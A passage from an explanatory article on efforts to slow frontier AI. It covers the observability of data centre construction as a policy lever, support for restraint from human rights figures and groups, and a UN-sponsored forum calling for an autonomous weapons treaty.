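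Data centre construction is much easier to observe than a model's perplexity. Inspectors can see whether a company is pouring concrete, and a data centre takes long enough to build that officials have time to act. But if only construction were halted, companies could still train more capable models in existing data centres, build new ones in other countries, and improve their algorithms, so the halt might slow the frontier only modestly. It would also restrict computing for hospitals and scientists.

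Amodei called opposition to data centres "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI". Even if he is right, a town can vote on a data centre, which helps explain why the idea has attracted people who have never heard of recursive self-improvement.

### Have human rights officials and groups joined in?

Some prominent human rights figures now support restraint on frontier AI. Mary Robinson, UN High Commissioner for Human Rights from 1997 to 2002, signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Guterres, who heads the UN but is not a human rights official, has appealed for pacing. The current High Commissioner's office's position on slowing frontier AI is less clear.

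Rights groups have at least aired the idea of a moratorium. *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*, by the Business and Human Rights Centre, appeared in the opinion section of a rights organisation's website on 30 September 2026. Publishing the piece does not commit the organisation to a moratorium, but it contrasts with 2023, when Amnesty International and others mainly warned that fears of an AI apocalypse were drawing attention away from people AI was already harming.

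Cooperation has gone further on weapons. That September the UN human rights office and the Future of Life Institute helped sponsor a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The rights office had long worried about what such weapons do to people, and the institute about losing control of powerful AI, so both could support the same limit without agreeing on which danger mattered more.
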